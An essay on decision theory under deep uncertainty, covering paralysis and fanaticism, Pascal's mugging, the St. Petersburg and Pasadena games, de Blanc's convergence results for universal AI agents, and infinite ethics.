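# Analysis paralysis and fanaticism: how agents fail under deep uncertainty

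## Deep uncertainty and the two ways of failing under it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a government, a company or a computer program. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can at least list what might happen and assign a probability to each possibility, but often it cannot. A ministry that sets climate policy with the year 2100 in mind has no record of similar past cases from which to estimate probabilities, and it may not know which possibilities to list.

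Under deep uncertainty, an agent can fail in two opposite ways. It can do nothing because its decision rules never select an option, which philosophers call *paralysis*. Or it can give up a reliable benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. *Fanaticism* is the thesis that it ought to make this trade, however small the chance, if the prize is large enough.

### From risk to deep uncertainty

Most later distinctions between risk and uncertainty descend from the one the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Someone who faces a risk knows how the outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. Someone who faces uncertainty has no such group to consult, because the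 situation is too nearly unique. Knight added that a person with a single isolated case to decide will treat a mere opinion about the odds like any other probability, so the distinction may not affect how people act. Whether an agent *should* treat such an opinion as a probability is still in dispute.

"Deep uncertainty" is a later term from policy analysis. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies it to cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in those models, and the value of the possible outcomes. In climate policy, these might be the effect of warming on economic growth, the chance that clean energy becomes cheap, and how much weight people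 alive in 2100 should carry against people alive now. Knight's uncertainty is roughly the second item, the probabilities. Because the definition includes disagreement, a committee can face deep uncertainty even if each member is sure. A single agent faces it when it cannot settle on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their values.

Lempert and colleagues object to having experts estimate the probabilities and then deciding as usual. They argue that nobody can know the likelihood of the events that may dominate the far future, such as a radical invention or a political revolution, and that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also expect contending parties to pick whatever probabilities favour the policy they already want. This last objection is about politics and does not apply to a lone, honest agent. The first is the serious one, though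 a defender of the usual method can reply, much as Knight did, that an agent always has some degree of belief, even an ill-informed one.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale of uncertainty that W. E. Walker and colleagues proposed in 2003. The first level below certainty is statistical uncertainty, which is roughly Knight's risk. The next is scenario uncertainty, where one can list outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. It is followed by recognised ignorance, where even the basis for a list is weak, and then by a state in which people do not know that they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty for an agent that can give a range of probabilities but no single figure. Much of the philosophical argument concerns agents in that position. Further down the scale, an agent may fail to conceive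 of an outcome and so cannot include it in any calculation.

### One choice, two failures

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A saves 100 lives for sure. Option B has a tiny probability *p* of saving 10²⁰ lives and otherwise saves nobody. That is more than ten billion times the Earth's present population, but numbers this large do come up when people count future generations. Ten billion lives a century for a billion years would make 10¹⁷, even without settling other star systems.

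A and B are *prospects*: sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The *expected value* of a prospect is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If every life counts equally, A has an expected value of 100 lives and B of *p* × 10²⁰. At *p* = 10⁻¹², B's expected value is 100 million lives, so an agent that maximises expected value takes B. It lets 100 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving anyone. At *p* = 10⁻²⁰, B's expected value is one life, so the same agent takes A. The agent is indifferent at *p* = 10⁻¹⁸, where both options have an expected value of 100 lives.

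*Expected utility* is the same kind of sum, but over a utility function *u*, which need not rise in proportion to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it as the sum of each pᵢ × u(xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the outcomes. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, A has an expected utility of 10 and B, at *p* = 10⁻¹², has only 0.01, so the agent chooses A and saves the 100. But B wins again once its prize passes 10²⁶ lives, because the square root grows without limit, though slowly. A utility function that grows without limit is called *unbounded*.

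A *bounded* function stays between fixed upper and lower limits. If the utility of saving *n* lives is n/(n + 1,000,000), it approaches 1 but never reaches it. A is then worth about 0.0001, and B can never be worth more than *p*. Whenever *p* is below about one in 10,000, this agent chooses A, however large the prize is.

We can compare some prospects without a utility function. One prospect has *stochastic dominance* over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on the subject, gives the example of a 60% chance of saving two lives and a 40% chance of saving one, which dominates a 50% chance of each. Dominance does not settle the choice between A and B, because A is more likely to save at least 100 people and B is more likely to save more than 100.

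Theorists usually ask that an agent's preferences meet two further conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states as axioms. *Transitivity* requires that an agent that likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, also likes A at least as well as C. Someone who would rather save 100 people than 90, and 90 than 80, but not 100 than 80, violates it. *Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent likes one at least as well as the other. An agent that has no preference between A and B, but doesn't consider them equally good either, violates completeness.

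Such an agent need not be confused. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, and an agent with *imprecise credences* has a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function is one member's opinion. Suppose the evidence about B allows any *p* from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹². Then B's expected value ranges from one life to a hundred million. Members who put *p* above 10⁻¹⁸ favour B and the others favour A, so the agent as a whole has no ranking.

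This differs from indifference. If the two options had been tied, one extra life saved by A would have broken the tie. Here, raising the number A saves from 100 to 101 only moves the dividing line from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the committee is as split as before.

An agent that insists on a single probability gets an answer, but the answer depends on which probability it picks. If it picks 10⁻¹⁷, B is worth 1,000 lives and the agent gambles. If it picks 10⁻¹⁹, B is worth ten lives and the agent saves the 100. By hypothesis, its evidence doesn't favour either number over the other.

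### Kinds of paralysis

Being unable to rank options is one cause of inaction, but not the most reliable one. Williamson argued in 2010 that incomparable options leave an agent unable to decide, and counted this against imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent such incomparability was one of the reasons for adopting them. Both sides can be right, because whether the agent acts depends on a second rule. An agent that may take any option that no other option beats will pick A or B, while one that moves only when some option beats the status quo will stay where it is.

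A related problem arises even when evidence is not scarce. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a universe with infinitely many happy and unhappy people. No finite act changes either infinite total, so under a theory that judges acts by total value, feeding the starving is no better than committing genocide. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

Other rules fail by forbidding every option. For example, an ambulance driver might refuse to do anything that has any chance of causing a death. Driving off might kill a pedestrian, but staying parked is also a choice, and it might kill the patient. More information will not help, because both options will always carry some chance of causing a death.

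An agent can also have a perfectly good ranking and put off acting for ever. Imagine a fund that could save 100 lives this year, 200 if it waits until next year, 400 the year after, and so on without end. In any given year one more year of waiting is better than spending, and a trustee who always takes the better course never saves anyone. Every step is correct by the trustee's own standard. The trouble is that the series has no last step and hence no best time to stop. (Waiting until a set date, or for a particular piece of news, is an ordinary decision and no kind of paralysis.)

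The remaining kind is deliberation that never ends. An agent that refuses to choose between A and B until it has traced every consequence of each will not finish. If it first tries to calculate how much thinking the choice deserves, it also has to decide how much thinking that calculation deserves. Such an agent never reaches a decision, unlike the trustee, who decides every year to wait.

People who advise governments see inaction as a practical danger. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) write that when methods such as cost-benefit analysis fail because of uncertainty, people often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

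### Ideal and practical agents

Philosophers often write about an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and full access to its own beliefs. Practical agents, human or artificial, have neither. The distinction matters because a faster computer would eliminate only some of these failures.

Endless deliberation is mostly a problem for practical agents, since an ideal agent completes any finite calculation at once. Faster calculation would not help the ambulance driver or the trustee. Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal agent could also lack a ranking of its options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precise probabilities think that only limited computing power and self-knowledge keep people from having exact credences, while defenders of imprecise ones think that even an ideal agent may lack exact credences, and perhaps ought to, when its evidence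 is poor. On the first view, an ideal agent would have one value for *p* and would rank A against B, but on the second it could be as unable to rank them as anyone else.

Practical agents also need methods they can carry out. Lempert and colleagues use computers to test policies on hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for one that does reasonably well across a wide range of them. They still have to sample from the possibilities. For example, Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which Robalino and Lempert (2000) used 1,611 combinations of parameter values to represent a space too large to search. This approach is closely related to *satisficing*, which means taking an option that meets a set standard without searching for the best. The method may be sound advice for a ministry even if an ideal agent would do something else. Likewise, a proof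 that an ideal agent must be fanatical would not show, without further argument, that a ministry should try to imitate one.

### Fanaticism and ordinary boldness

Many sensible choices favour a long shot. *Tiny probabilities of great value* first compares a charity that is certain to save one person with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people in expectation, and a donor who picks it is bold, perhaps admirably so. The essay then lowers the probability and raises the number of lives until the charity has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. This also saves ten lives in expectation, but many people balk at choosing it.

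Fanaticism is the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some greater good such that having that probability of the greater good is better than having the lesser one for certain. A donor who accepts one chance in a million is not a fanatic if there is some smaller chance they would refuse however large the prize. A fanatic can still turn down long shots. The maximiser of expected value turned down B at *p* = 10⁻²⁰, and would accept it only if the prize rose above 10²² lives. Applied to harms, fanaticism implies that an agent should accept a certain loss of 100 lives to remove a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a sufficiently large disaster.

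If value has no upper limit, an agent that maximises expected value is fanatical even when it knows every probability exactly. Deep uncertainty makes the problem worse, because anyone can propose a probability like 10⁻²⁰ and no data will ever be able to test it. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger exploits this to extract money with an incredible promise. But an agent that rejects fanaticism must either be timid, passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity.

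Philosophers study paralysis and fanaticism together because fixing one can cause the other. Bostrom considers a rule that ends infinitarian paralysis by ranking acts first on their chances of infinite good and infinite bad, using finite values only to break ties. He finds that the rule would require an agent to destroy a million human species for a 0.00000000000001% greater chance of an infinite good.

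## How Pascal's mugging defeats a maximiser of expected value

In the original version of Pascal's mugging, the stranger makes a threat instead of a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post about how an artificial intelligence might reason, imagined someone who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. (The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and this one is far too large to write out.) Most people would laugh and walk on, but Yudkowsky worried that a machine built to multiply probabilities by values would pay.

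### The offer in the alley

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue in *Analysis*, replaces the threat with a reward and uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He puts the chance that the mugger would pay up at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and far lower if the promise were 2,000 times the contents, because he doubts that the man has that much money. Pascal is safe so far because his credence falls as the promise grows.

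The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. He asks for a single probability that he would keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal puts it at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only then does the mugger name the reward. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which counts as one unit of utility, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for it. Pascal's expected gain is

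10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 units.

Pascal's utility function is unbounded, and he values every extra day as much as the last. He can find no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet. Naming a lower probability would not have saved him, because the mugger could have raised the offer, for example to 10³² days if Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who reward only unbelievers. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the wager favours neither belief nor unbelief. Another reply is that infinite values don't make sense. Neither reply works against Bostrom's mugger, who answers Pascal's doubts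 about infinity by assuring him that his powers are "strictly finite". With finite payoffs, a slightly higher probability or a slightly larger prize gives one option a higher expected value than the other.

### A sum that never settles

Pascal's obvious mistake was to assign the same probability to every promise. He should have lowered it as the promises grew. But how fast he lowered it would also matter, as an older puzzle shows.

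Nicolas Bernoulli described what we now call the St. Petersburg game in a letter of 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip the prize is 2, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. *Tiny probabilities of great value* counts the prizes in happy lives. Each further flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every term in the expected value is the same:

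½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A maximiser of expected value should therefore give up any finite number of lives to play. Yet three games in four yield 4 lives or fewer, and only one in 512 yields more than 1,000.

One rebuttal to the St. Petersburg game is that no bank could pay the larger prizes. If the bank runs out at about a trillion (2⁴⁰), the game is worth only 41. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that this makes the mugging the deeper problem. The rebuttal gives the player a reason to think that the bank is lying, but Pascal already thinks that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ accounts for that. The rebuttal also fails for a St. Petersburg player who grants even a tiny chance that the bank is unlimited, because a tiny fraction of an infinite sum is still infinite.

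In the St. Petersburg game, probabilities fall exactly as fast as prizes rise. Under a common way of assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence, they fall more slowly. Ray Solomonoff's formal version of Occam's razor treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million. But a short program can describe an enormous number. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and Yudkowsky's mugger uses four. Each extra arrow adds only a few bits to the program, so the probability falls only modestly.

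The table compares the St. Petersburg prizes with prizes of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which grow faster.

| n | Probability (2⁻ⁿ) | St. Petersburg prize | Contribution | Faster prize | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 4,294,967,296 | 134,217,728 |

In the last column, each possibility adds more to the total than all the likelier ones before it combined, or almost as much at the start. An agent that adds up such a series keeps finding that the next, less probable hypothesis outweighs everything it has considered so far.

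Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, argues that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ days is too small to cause the problem. Even a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives poses no difficulty if the story behind it takes more than 332 bits to specify, because its prior probability is then below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But to offset a promise of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to be more than a googol bits long, and nobody thinks that it is. The criticism applies if Pascal lets his credence fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal had agreed to a single credence in advance, so any sufficiently large promise will persuade him.

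The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the trouble is general. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that acts and perceives in turn, for ever, and that compares *policies*, or complete rules for what to do after any history. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could generate, and some program can calculate a floor under those probabilities, as one can with 2⁻ⁿ.
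- The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can confirm this: for any figure, it can find some finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility.

Given these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is undefined. The proof uses a function B(*n*), the largest number that any of the first *n* programs in a list will output. No program can calculate B, and for any function that a program can calculate, B is larger at infinitely many values of *n*. De Blanc constructs a sequence of environments that fit everything the agent has seen so far and then deliver utilities as large as B(*n*). For infinitely many of these environments, the utility multiplied by the environment's probability is at least 1, so the sum of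 these products cannot converge to a finite value.

This theorem doesn't involve anyone making the agent an offer. If every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility, the agent cannot rank its policies and so has no way to choose between them. This is one of the routes to paralysis, and not quite the fanaticism we expected from a maximiser.

De Blanc thinks the second assumption is the most questionable, and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Dropping it blocks the proof but does not guarantee that the sums converge. The agent could also avoid the proof by ruling out some computable environments, or by having a utility function that no program can calculate. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), shows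 that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a related condition for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with a Solomonoff-style prior. To ensure that a best policy exists, it requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events late enough in a history make very little difference to the history's value.

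### Hanson's leverage penalty

To refuse the mugger while keeping both expected value and an unbounded utility function, an agent has to assign probabilities that fall as fast as the payoffs rise. It also needs a reason for doing so other than wanting to refuse. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one, which Yudkowsky calls a *leverage penalty*. If the fates of *N* people each depend on only a few people's decisions, then only a few people can be in a position to decide the fates of all *N*. Someone picked at random from everyone who exists therefore has a chance of about 1/*N* of being one of them. Multiplying that chance by the *N* lives at stake gives a product that stays small however large *N* is.

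The leverage penalty applies even without a mugger, to any hypothesis on which an agent's choices affect a vast number of others. But the penalty is not enough by itself. An agent that gives the mugger a chance of exactly 1/*N* of saving *N* lives still values the offer at one life, though it can bargain the price down to a penny. It also faces infinitely many such hypotheses, each worth one life, so their sum is infinite. *Pascal's Muggle* therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity, which should make the sum converge.

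The argument counts people, but Bostrom's mugger promises all the extra days to Pascal himself. To cover that offer, a defender would have to count moments of life instead. The day of the mugging would then be one of 10¹⁸ days, and very unlikely to be the one the rest depend on. Yudkowsky suggests restating the argument in terms of points in a network of causes, which might cover the mugger's offer.

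His main objection is that no feasible evidence could overcome a prior this low. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives, and when the agent refuses, the mugger tears open the sky and shows the agent the console from which he runs the universe. To raise a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds, the agent would need more than a googol bits of evidence, but human senses deliver only about a million bits a second. The agent would go on believing that the mugger was lying, because it would always be more likely that the agent's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and made it hallucinate the scene.

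Yudkowsky's second example is more worrying because it involves no magician. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Anyone alive today would then have enormous leverage over the future, so the agent has to reject the equations however well they fit the data.

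The penalty does not rule out stakes on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky estimates that if the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, the prior chance of being one of the hundred billion humans in a position to affect it is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence would offset that improbability, and looking around a room provides far more.

Even at a googolplex, the agent's actions may be more sensible than its beliefs. Suppose the sight of the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The agent's probability rises from 1/*N* to a billion over *N*, which is still negligible, but multiplied by *N* lives it gives a billion lives in expectation. So the agent pays the five dollars while remaining sure that the money will do no good. How much it would pay depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise, which seems about right. Yudkowsky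 still finds the state of mind suspect, and says he would instead conclude that his original probability was a mistake. This departs from Bayes' rule, an inconsistency he accepts as a result of limited computing power. He calls the double penalty the best candidate he knows of and the problem wide open.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the "dogmatic" reply that one can be nearly certain the mugger is lying or mistaken. It presents this as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but grants that an agent whose prior penalises large payoffs would still take some long-shot gambles.

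### Karnofsky's adjustment for rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks people like Bostrom's Pascal go wrong by treating a rough estimate as an expected value. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) begins with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are little evidence and most restaurants are not that good. Similarly, an agent should combine any estimate with a *prior*, which is what it expected before seeing the estimate, and give less weight to whichever of the two is less precise.

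Karnofsky assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the agent's past experience suggest that actions have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone now claims that an action is worth *X*, on evidence so thin that the error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

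adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is reduced to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the agent should care less as the mugger promises more. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of assuming that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless. Under that assumption, a claim of *X* is still worth 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

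Karnofsky designed the adjustment for comparing charities, and it is sound advice about rough estimates. Whether it solves the mugging depends on two assumptions. The first is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the standard deviation of the error stayed at 10 whatever the claim, the adjusted value would be *X*/101, and a large enough claim would win again. The second is that true values follow a bell curve, which makes the chance that an action's true value lies 100 standard deviations above the average less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that one should adjust estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution is the right one for the mugger's case. His objection seems decisive to me, because a Solomonoff-style prior thins out much more slowly at the far end, where the mugger's claim lies.

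The method also depends heavily on a prior that nobody can state with confidence, as Karnofsky admits. Another commenter, David Barry, supposed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was in the top 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of ten across the middle 95% of charities, but for about $4,500 if it varies by a factor of 10,000.

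Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, considers what happens if Pascal corrects for errors in his estimate of the *probability* that a mugger is honest. In the simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so whatever he guesses, the true chance is on average about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher figure, he should therefore halve the value of any offer. That is enough to reject a mugger who promises an apparent return of 50%. But Bostrom's offer, which appeared to be worth 100 times as much as the wallet, is still worth about 50 times as much after the correction, so Pascal would still accept it.

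The correction also has the perverse effect that Pascal refuses the mugger who looks more honest and pays the one who looks less honest. If Pascal guesses the lower probability, his guess is probably too low, so he should revise the value of the offer upwards. To promise an apparent 50% return on that guess, a mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth more than 7,500 units at the average probability. Wider errors can make the discount larger, but Russell finds that it is always finite, so Pascal would still accept some larger offer.

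### The many-muggers reply

Hiller and Hasan object that Pascal has considered only one side of the choice. They do not dispute the size of the probabilities. In their continuation of Bostrom's scene, a stranger points to the mugger's friends, one of whom might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely *because* he kept his wallet. This is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's offer, which is also absurd. For every far-fetched way that paying could bring a reward, there is an equally far-fetched way that refusing could bring the same reward. These possibilities cancel out, leaving only the value of the wallet.

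Hiller and Hasan distinguish this from ignoring small probabilities. Their Pascal still counts the slight harm that his car's emissions may do, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. He sets aside a remote possibility only when he finds a matching one with the opposite effect. The mugger's trick was to mention only one of the two possibilities.

The reply that the possible good and harm cancel out is most convincing when there is no mugger. Someone who imagines that typing a certain string of letters will save a vast population has no more reason to type it than to avoid it. A real mugger supplies evidence, however weak, so the reply then works only if the two possibilities still cancel exactly. In the discussion below *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky argues that they won't, because people who say they will do something are at least slightly more likely to do it.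 Even if the difference in probability is only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 lives gives a number that is still practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with limitless powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the request for it is itself evidence against the powers. That seems right, and it undermines the claim that the mugger's words must count in his favour. But it doesn't make paying and refusing equally likely to bring the reward. If paying is even slightly less likely to bring it, a maximiser should refuse whatever the consequences, even if handing over five dollars would save a city from burning. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a negative difference. The reply works only if Pascal has no reason to favour either side. Hiller and Hasan accept this, saying that perhaps one possibility really is likelier, but Pascal cannot tell which.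 They also concede that if the totals did differ, perhaps he should pay.

A mathematical problem also arises when both sets of possibilities have infinite totals, because the result depends on how one pairs the possibilities. Suppose the possible rewards for paying contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected value, and those for refusing contribute the same. Matching equal contributions gives a difference of zero. Matching the 2 for paying with the 1 for refusing, the 4 with the 2, the 8 with the 4 and so on gives paying an infinite advantage. Hiller and Hasan pair outcomes of equal probability and equal value, which is the natural choice, but the definition of expected value does not include this rule.

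Some long shots also have no obvious counterpart. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the magician with a man in a pub who wants a pint. He appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these chances are symmetrical too. Where they are not, and an agent has slight reason to think one act makes a vast future more likely, the many-muggers reply gives the agent no grounds for refusing.

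## How a careful agent comes to do nothing

The agent in de Blanc's theorem cannot rank its policies because its utility is unbounded, and more computing power would not help. An ideal agent can also stall because acting later would always be better, or because its rule for avoiding disaster counts against every option.

### Adding to infinity

An agent can fall into infinitarian paralysis without being sure that the universe is infinite. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Whatever it does, even if it feeds a starving village, the expected amounts of good and bad are both infinite, and the difference between them is undefined.

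Bostrom points out that theories based on averages do no better, because a finite act cannot shift an average over infinitely many people. Someone who faces Pascal's wager can reply that they don't want anything infinitely much. An agent that values a world by adding up the lives in it cannot give that reply, because it must assign infinite value to infinitely many good lives.

The most natural repair compares worlds place by place instead of total by total. Suppose one immortal's well-being on successive days is 2, 2, 2, 2, … and another's is 1, 3, 1, 1, … Both sums are infinite, but over any three or more days the first immortal is ahead. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan built a rule on this idea. Under their rule, one world is better than another if any finite collection of places can be enlarged until that world is ahead and stays ahead, however many more places are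 added. If feeding the village leaves the rest of the universe as it was, the world with the fed village is better, which is the right result in the case that made paralysis look absurd.

It doesn't rank two worlds when each does better in infinitely many places, as with 3, 2, 3, 2, … and 4, 0, 4, 0, … If the numbers are days in a life, we can add them up in order, and the first life is ahead from the fourth day on. But people have no such natural order. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms, in which two out of every three guests are happy, and another in which only one in three is. Counting by room number, the first hotel is better. Yet both contain infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many unhappy ones, so the manager of the second could turn it into the first by having guests swap rooms. This would change nobody's well-being, so a utilitarian can hardly call it an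 improvement.

Uncertainty adds another difficulty, because these rules only rank worlds. An agent choosing between a middling world for sure and a gamble between a better one and a worse one also needs to know *how much* better and worse they are. The average value per region of space and time gives numbers for some worlds, but a finite act doesn't change it. Another option is hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic so that an infinite number plus one is larger than the number alone. But whether the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … then represents a larger number than 0, 1, 0, 1, … depends on an arbitrary choice made in setting up the system.

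Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are fairly optimistic about the ordinary case, in which an agent can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe. Under many of the proposed repairs, such an agent may reason as if only that part existed. They consider the problem unsolved when an act might have infinite effects, which is physically improbable but not impossible. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On infinite ethics* that becoming a fanatic about infinities would not help much, because the agent would still have to compare one infinite outcome with another.

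### The Pasadena game

An expected value can be undefined even when every outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, as in the St. Petersburg game, but the prizes alternate with penalties.

| Flips | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
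| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

Added in this order, the contributions approach a total of about 0.69. If they are added in a repeating pattern of two prizes and then one penalty, the total approaches about 1.04, although every term still appears exactly once. Any other total can be reached by choosing a suitable order. The table orders the terms by number of flips, but a wheel of fortune could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities and no flips, so the flips give no reason to prefer that order. The game therefore has no expected value, and an agent that maximises expected value has no reason to play it or to refuse.

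The agent can't isolate the problem, because an option with a 99% chance of saving 100 lives and a 1% chance of leading to a Pasadena game has no expected value either. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that every real option has this problem. Our descendants might spread to clusters of worlds so far apart that no disaster can reach more than one cluster, and each cluster might be at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. Wilkinson approximates the resulting prospect with what he calls the Aquila game, in which a future at least a hundred times larger is only about ten times less likely. Larger futures therefore contribute more to the expected value sum. Life in them might be good or wretched on average, so the sum has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part.

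The model is speculative, but the argument only requires an agent to give it some probability above zero. Such an agent cannot even conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. To avoid this, it would have to rule the model out completely, and few people know enough about the far future to be that certain.

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to restore a ranking. Mark Colyvan's *relative expectation theory* compares options in pairs. Its later form lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best and takes the expected difference. The Altadena game, for example, pays one unit more than the Pasadena game after every possible run of flips, so it is one unit better. The theory also favours saving a child today if the prospects for the far future are the same either way. But it cannot compare the Aquila game with a sure outcome, so it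 cannot rank options that reduce the risk of human extinction, which affects whether there will be a far future at all.

Kenny Easwaran defines a game's *weak expectation* as the figure that its average payoff would very probably approach over many plays. For the Pasadena game this is about 0.69. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* objects that the figure can be a very poor guide to a single play. The Aquila game doesn't have a weak expectation, because its average payoff doesn't approach any one figure.

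The standard axioms of decision theory don't help us choose between such proposals. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover discuss Terrence Fine's proof that any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games are consistent with those axioms. An agent could satisfy all the axioms and still value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, even though the Altadena game pays more whatever happens. Hájek and Nover conclude that decision theory needs new axioms.

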